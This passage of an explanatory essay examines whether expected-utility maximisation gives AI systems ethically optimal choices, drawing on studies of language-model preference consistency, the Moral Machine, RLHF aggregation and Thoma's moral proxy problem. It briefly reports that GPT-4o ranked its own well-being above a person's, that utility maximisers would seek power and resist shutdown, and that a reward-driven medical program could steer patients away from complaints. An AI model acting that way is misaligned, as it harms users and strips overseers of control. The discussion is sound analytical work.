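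Changing the wording of a choice is a particularly good test because some changes shouldn't matter morally. If 300 people are ill, "100 will be saved" and "200 will die" describe the same outcome. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests models with such changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the results of consistency tests on language models "prompt-, model-, version-, and domain-sensitive", so what Mazeika and colleagues found in two related models may not hold for others.

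Models are also inconsistent when they have to give amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports models' estimates of the price change that would make a user indifferent between two offers. If one offer is worth $10 more than a second, and the second is worth $5 more than a third, the first should be worth $15 more than the third. The models' estimates don't add up this way. These were commercial offers, but designers who asked a model for the exchange rate between honesty and distress might well run into the same problem.

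*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that every model fell well short of satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option doesn't change how a model chooses between the first two. This condition is different from the vNM axiom of Independence, but a model that violates it may not, when given more than two options, follow a utility function fitted to its choices between pairs.

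### Models and lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. A lottery's fitted utility came closer to its expected utility in larger models. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four vNM axioms and found that models obeyed them more often when they reasoned before answering. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that other researchers have exploited language models with money pumps.

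Tak and colleagues studied risky choices, mainly about money. With reasoning switched on, the model Qwen3-4B chose almost exactly by expected value, so it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5. The axioms don't require choosing this way, just as they don't require preferring a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one person for certain.

When prompted to act as if it were afraid, Qwen3-4B refused almost every gamble. Its choices were very different from those of the neutral version, but it complied with the axioms only modestly less. A test of coherence would therefore hardly help designers decide which version's attitude to risk was appropriate.

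### What a good fit would prove

Mazeika and colleagues used their fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

These ratios partly reflect how they were calculated. For each group, the researchers fitted a curve on which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from one life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Suppose a model is so insensitive to numbers that saving ten times as many people adds only 0.2 to the utility. If it also assigns 0.2 more utility to saving Japanese people than to saving the same number of people from another group, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. A large ratio can therefore come from a slight bias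 combined with insensitivity to numbers. That would still be a serious fault, but a different one from valuing each Japanese life ten times as much.

It is also unclear how far models act on these utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour, although the utilities predicted choices between pairs well.

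But if the fit were perfect and GPT-4o always acted on the fitted utility function, its choices would satisfy the axioms and it would still value people's lives according to their nationality. Its coherence wouldn't be a reason to let it allocate donated kidneys. Mazeika and colleagues consider these exchange rates a defect and propose retraining models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, so they too judge the function by a standard that doesn't come from the fit.

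The same is true of people. In the war experiment, someone who always spared every civilian and someone who always sacrificed them all would both be perfectly consistent, yet they would disagree in every scenario.

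## Would maximising such a function make an AI system's choices statistically optimal?

According to line 5 of the argument for ethical AI, a system that maximises the combined utility function makes the best ethical choice on average. Some people would call such choices "statistically optimal". The term could mean that the choices give the best average result in the long run, that they are the best estimate of what people would judge right, or that no other decision rule does better whatever the facts turn out to be.

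### The best average in the long run

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, an average of 1.5 people saved. If the centre faced this choice 100 times and the outcomes were independent, always choosing the second accident would save about 150 people, compared with exactly 100 from always choosing the first. The chance that it would save fewer than 100 is only about 0.04%.

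The gamble is so reliable here because of the law of large numbers. In one version of the law, a program makes n independent choices, and the utility of each result lies within a range of width R. The probability that the program's actual average utility differs by d or more from the average expected utility of the options it chose is at most

R² / (4nd²).

However small d is, this limit approaches zero as n grows. Over enough choices, a program that always picks the option with the highest expected utility will almost certainly get a better average than one that keeps picking options that are worse by some fixed amount. This is a good reason to maximise expected utility when there are many independent choices with limited stakes.

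A higher average isn't a reason to gamble when the choice comes up only once. No single rescue can save the average of 1.5 people. Thoma also considers a version in which the team has only a 34% chance of saving the three people. The gamble still saves slightly more people on average (1.02), but it has a 66% chance of saving nobody. The centre can't make up for a failure later if it never faces such a choice again.

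Different one-off choices also average out over time, but only if no single choice matters more than all the rest together. If a program makes 10,000 decisions about appointments and one about evacuating a hospital, the evacuation decision may determine nearly all of its average utility.

The argument also fails when the stakes keep growing. Suppose a health agency can repeatedly risk its whole vaccine stock on a production method that triples the stock with probability 0.6 and otherwise destroys it. Each gamble multiplies the expected stock by 1.8, so an agency that maximises the expected number of doses always accepts. After ten rounds, the expected stock is about 357 times the original, but there is a 99.4% chance that no vaccine is left.

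For AI systems, the most doubtful condition is that outcomes are statistically independent, because many copies of one system can make the same mistake. Suppose the rescue centre's 50% reflects ignorance. The true chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it is the same at every such accident because the teams all use the same equipment. The gamble still saves 1.5 people on average. But if the true chance is below one in three, always gambling saves fewer lives in the long run than never gambling. The probability of this is one in three, and even a million dispatches wouldn't reduce it. If the chance of success instead varied independently from one accident to the next, repetition would remove nearly all of the risk.

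A mistake in the utility function is worse still. If the medical program gives honesty too little weight, its good and bad luck with individual patients will average out over a million conversations, but the error will remain in every copy.

The proof of the vNM theorem compares lotteries that each take place once. It doesn't depend on the law of large numbers, so one-off choices aren't counterexamples to the theorem. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't guarantee the highest long-run average of lives saved, or of anything else we can measure independently. The axioms allow caution, as in the choice between saving one life and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. A cautious rescue centre with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 for saving nobody, one person and three people would always take the certain rescue. Over 100 dispatches, it would save about 50 fewer people than a centre that gambles.

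### The best estimate of what people would judge right

If nobody knows the correct moral weights, a designer could try to estimate what people in general would choose. The best-known attempt used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, took 18,254,285 of these decisions, made by 1,303,778 people, and turned them into a system that can choose for the car:

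1. They described each option by 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs.
2. They fitted a set of weights to each voter's answers. An option's score for a voter is the sum of its 23 numbers, each multiplied by that voter's weight for it.
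3. They averaged the weights of all the voters.
4. Faced with a new dilemma, the system chooses the option that scores highest on the average weights.

The second step assumes that voters choose by score, but with some random error. If β is a voter's list of weights and x and z are the lists of numbers for two options, then

probability of choosing x over z = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ is a curve that equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same and approaches 1 as x's lead grows. The best-fitting weights are those that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

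Noothigattu and colleagues proved an optimality result about the last step. It concerns a very large election in which every vote comes from the averaged model, random errors included. The option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never makes an option lose because someone ranked it higher. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the designers don't have to choose among them.

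But the votes in that election are predictions from models of the voters. To check the averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choices in 3,000 test cases with the result of a vote among the separate voter models. They matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. The researchers couldn't compare the choices with a real vote, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted in those cases. In simulations, where the true weights were known, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, but the average Moral Machine voter gave only about 14 answers.

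So the averaged model summarises the fitted models well, but the fitted models may be rather poor models of the voters. Better data could fix that. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a later project with a Pittsburgh food charity, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions and the fitted models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy.

Even a perfect estimate of public opinion wouldn't show that the public is right. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether a car should consider gender and profession when deciding who dies. They hope that careless answers will cancel out across many voters, and quote the suggestion that a combined system could be morally better than any individual. That could happen if people's moral mistakes were independent, but combining votes doesn't remove a prejudice that most voters share.

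The fitted scores also reflect how reliably people choose one option over another, which may differ from how much better they think it is. As Noothigattu and colleagues point out about a similar study of kidney patients, if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is nine times as valuable.

Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its share of the population. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a simplified population of two groups, each with its own weights. In their model, a minority with 30% of the voters gets its way in about 26% of disputed cases if the groups disagree about half of all pairs of options, and in about 12% if they disagree about five pairs in six. When the two sets of weights are nearly opposite, the minority's weights mostly cancel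 part of the majority's and hardly change which options rank highest.

Those figures depend on the assumption that everyone reports their weights honestly. If people exaggerate to get their way, the majority can offset whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups settle into stable strategies, the majority wins every dispute. Following one randomly chosen voter would remove the incentive to exaggerate and give each group its proportional share, but few people would want one random person's preferences to determine whom a car kills.

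Seth Baum argued in 2020 that anyone who bases a machine's ethics on society's views must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The Moral Machine includes whoever visited its website, measures their views by having them choose between two options, and averages the results. Each of these choices is a moral decision that comes before any statistics. Even a vote on whose views count would require a prior decision about who may vote.

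The same decisions arise in training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the chatbot to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling many people's comparisons in this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

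Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A Borda count gives each answer two points for a first place and one for a second, so B beats A by 140 points to 120, although 60 people prefer A to B. If we remove C, which came last, A wins by 60 to 40. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that removing losing options never changes the Borda winner in their system, but the proof applies to votes from their averaged model, and real groups with opposed views can vote like the 100 people here.

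*Position* (2026), which urges developers to align AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, argues that training on pooled feedback averages away contested judgements. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends relying less on observed preferences and more on axioms chosen in advance, because people broadly agree on axioms of rational preference, such as Transitivity. When people's rankings conflict, it suggests using only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. This avoids imposing a majority's view, but it would leave the medical program without guidance whenever one person puts honesty first and another puts comfort first.

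### A rule that no other rule always beats

Statisticians have a more exact notion of optimality, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on rules for acting on uncertain evidence. A loss function measures how bad each action would be in each possible state of the world, so each rule has an expected loss in each state. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

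Suppose some patients want to know their test results and others don't. The medical program asks each patient a screening question, and the answer matches the patient's real wish 80% of the time. Staying silent has a loss of 1 if the patient wants to know, and disclosing the results has a loss of 1 if the patient doesn't.

| Rule | Expected loss if the patient wants to know | Expected loss if the patient doesn't | Best if the share of patients who want to know is |
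|---|---|---|---|
| Always disclose | 0 | 1 | Above 80% |
| Follow the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | Between 20% and 80% |
| Never disclose | 1 | 0 | Below 20% |
| Do the opposite of the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | Never |

Doing the opposite of the answer is inadmissible, because following the answer is better in both states. The other three rules are admissible, and each has the lowest expected loss for some prior probability (one assigned before the patient answers). Wald proved, roughly, that any admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior probabilities. The proof has the same geometry as Nisan's fungibility theorem, with states of the world in place of values and prior probabilities in place of weights. Conversely, a rule is admissible if it minimises expected loss for prior probabilities that rule out no state, at least when there are finitely many states.

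This is a strong argument against wasting evidence, but it takes the loss function as given. Suppose half of all patients want to know. With the losses above, the program should follow the patient's answer. If staying silent towards someone who wants to know has a loss of 10 instead of 1, the program should always disclose, because that has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 1.1 for following the answer. If someone counts every disclosure as a harm and silence as harmless, never disclosing is the only admissible rule, so a policy of concealment can be statistically optimal in Wald's sense.

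We can't even recover the losses from an admissible rule, because multiplying the losses in one state by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying that state's prior odds by ten. For example, the people who built a program that always discloses may have thought that nearly everyone wants to know, or that silence is seriously wrong.

Wald's theorem also cannot justify expected utility to someone who doubts it. The theorem assumes that rules should be judged by their expected loss, so it gives no reason to ignore how widely the losses are spread.

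### Acting for one user or for thousands

Designers of an artificial agent usually start with an objective function, which scores how well the agent achieves its goals. For a self-driving car, the function might combine speed, fuel use and safety. The designers then program or train the agent to maximise its expected score. Thoma points out that this makes the agent risk neutral in pursuing its goals, so it never accepts a lower expected score in exchange for a narrower spread of results.

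The vNM axioms don't require that, as the cautious rescue centre shows. The neutrality comes from treating the objective function as a direct measure of value and then maximising its average. (Some people also reject Independence and want more caution than any utility function allows.)

Thoma doubts that risk neutrality is always right. In one of her cases, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing this person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that another car will crash into it, killing the other car's two occupants. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes, so a risk-neutral car would change lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

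To someone who decides for 100,000 such cases at once, however, staying in the lane seems unreasonably cautious. Always staying in the lane would kill about 300 people. Always changing lanes would kill about 200, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

So we need to know whom the car is acting for. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. If the car acts for its user, it should reflect the user's attitude to risk. The designer could let the user choose a risk setting, or adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, as people often do when they take risks on someone else's behalf. If the car acts for the designer or regulator, who controls many cars, it should be risk-neutral.

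Thoma sees problems whether or not designers defer to users. If they defer, they knowingly choose a policy that will almost certainly kill more people. If they don't, they impose one view on a matter where reasonable people differ, and the user has to live with a choice they would never have made. Users wouldn't each gain by accepting a common rule, as they would in a coordination problem, because one car's choice doesn't affect the risks that another car faces. Sharing responsibility between users and designers doesn't solve the problem either, since each could fairly object to being blamed for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

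The people who need rescuing, who are neither users nor designers, have better odds under the gamble even if the rescue case happens only once. Someone who knows they will be one of the four victims, but not which one, has a 25% chance of survival if the centre takes the certain rescue and a 37.5% chance if it gambles. That is a reason to save more lives on average, though it won't console the person the team could certainly have saved.

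A later objection, the "moral prior problem", is that the output of such a system depends on assumptions someone makes before it runs. Suppose the rescue centre can save one person for certain or have a 5% chance of saving all 30 people on a bus. The expected numbers of people saved are 1 and 1.5, as in Thoma's original case. If the choice comes up 1,125 times, always trying to save the bus passengers has only about a 0.3% chance of saving fewer people than always saving the one. If it comes up ten times, always trying for the bus has a 60% chance of saving nobody. Someone has to decide how many cases to consider together and how much risk of a worse total is acceptable. Maximising the expected number of lives saved avoids both questions only by assuming that the spread of results doesn't matter.

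The objection also covers technical choices that seem to have no moral content, such as how a programmer represents uncertainty about the chance of a successful rescue. A simulation might draw a new chance for each accident, or draw one chance and use it for all of them. This choice amounts to a claim about whether the centre's errors are shared. As we saw, always gambling is almost certain to save more lives in the long run if the errors are independent, but has a one-in-three chance of saving fewer if they are shared.

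### Should expected utility be the standard for AI at all?

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that 87% of the alignment papers in its sample use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong standard, partly because rationality doesn't require it. For many utility functions, finding the best option also takes an impossible amount of computation, so even a very capable system could only approximate it. We learn little from hearing that a system maximises some utility function, since a system that does nothing maximises one too. And for a wide range of utility functions, a capable maximiser would have reason to seek power and to stop people switching it off.

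Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather build systems that work like tools, which pursue a goal within one task and have no preference about which task they are doing. Such systems are hard to build. Suppose a medical program earns a reward of 10 for explaining a test result well and 4 for helping a patient to make a complaint. If it maximises its total reward for the day, it has an incentive to talk patients out of complaining. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest making results from different sequences of tasks incomparable. The program would then rank two ways of handling a complaint, but it wouldn't rank handling a complaint against explaining a test result.

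That may not be enough if the program can plan ahead. Suppose 90% of complaints are easy to handle and 10% are hard, and the program prefers the easy ones. If it switches to explaining test results half the time, whatever the complaint, it handles easy complaints 45% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and explains test results the other 50%. If it instead switches for every hard complaint and 44.4% of easy ones, it still explains test results 50% of the time, but all the complaints it handles are easy. The program prefers this second plan, so it still has a reason to steer patients with hard complaints towards something else.

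Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main proposal is to align each AI system with standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of with preferences. When people compare a chatbot's answers during training, they usually judge which one is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves. Their judgements are therefore better evidence about what makes a good assistant than about anyone's utility function.

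For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and adding up their enjoyment would favour building it, but a negotiated standard could give the copyright holders a veto. When people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, developers could give more weight to those it would harm, or even follow whoever objects most strongly. A good assistant would also recognise that some options are incomparable and help the user make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. For instance, the medical program could ask patients in advance how much they want to know.

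Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a single scale for ranking all consequences. Where no agreement exists, designers could ask what people would agree to. They could also let different groups use different systems, as long as those systems don't seriously harm outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against comfort.

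*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats this critique's point that human feedback aligns a model with the standards of a particular context rather than with its users' preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that the standards of a role may sometimes override a user's preferences.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that the standards of a role can themselves be incommensurable, so replacing preferences with standards doesn't avoid the problem. For example, the medical program's role requires it to be honest and to spare patients needless distress, the same two principles that conflicted in the first place. Asking patients in advance would settle many cases, but not the case of a patient who can no longer answer.

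Negotiation also takes time, and a system can't consult everyone before each decision. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use less demanding methods to approximate what the people affected would agree to. It mentions several ways to define the ideal agreement, including as the one nobody could reasonably reject or the one with the greatest total benefit. A designer who chose the greatest total benefit would again need a common scale to compare different people's gains.
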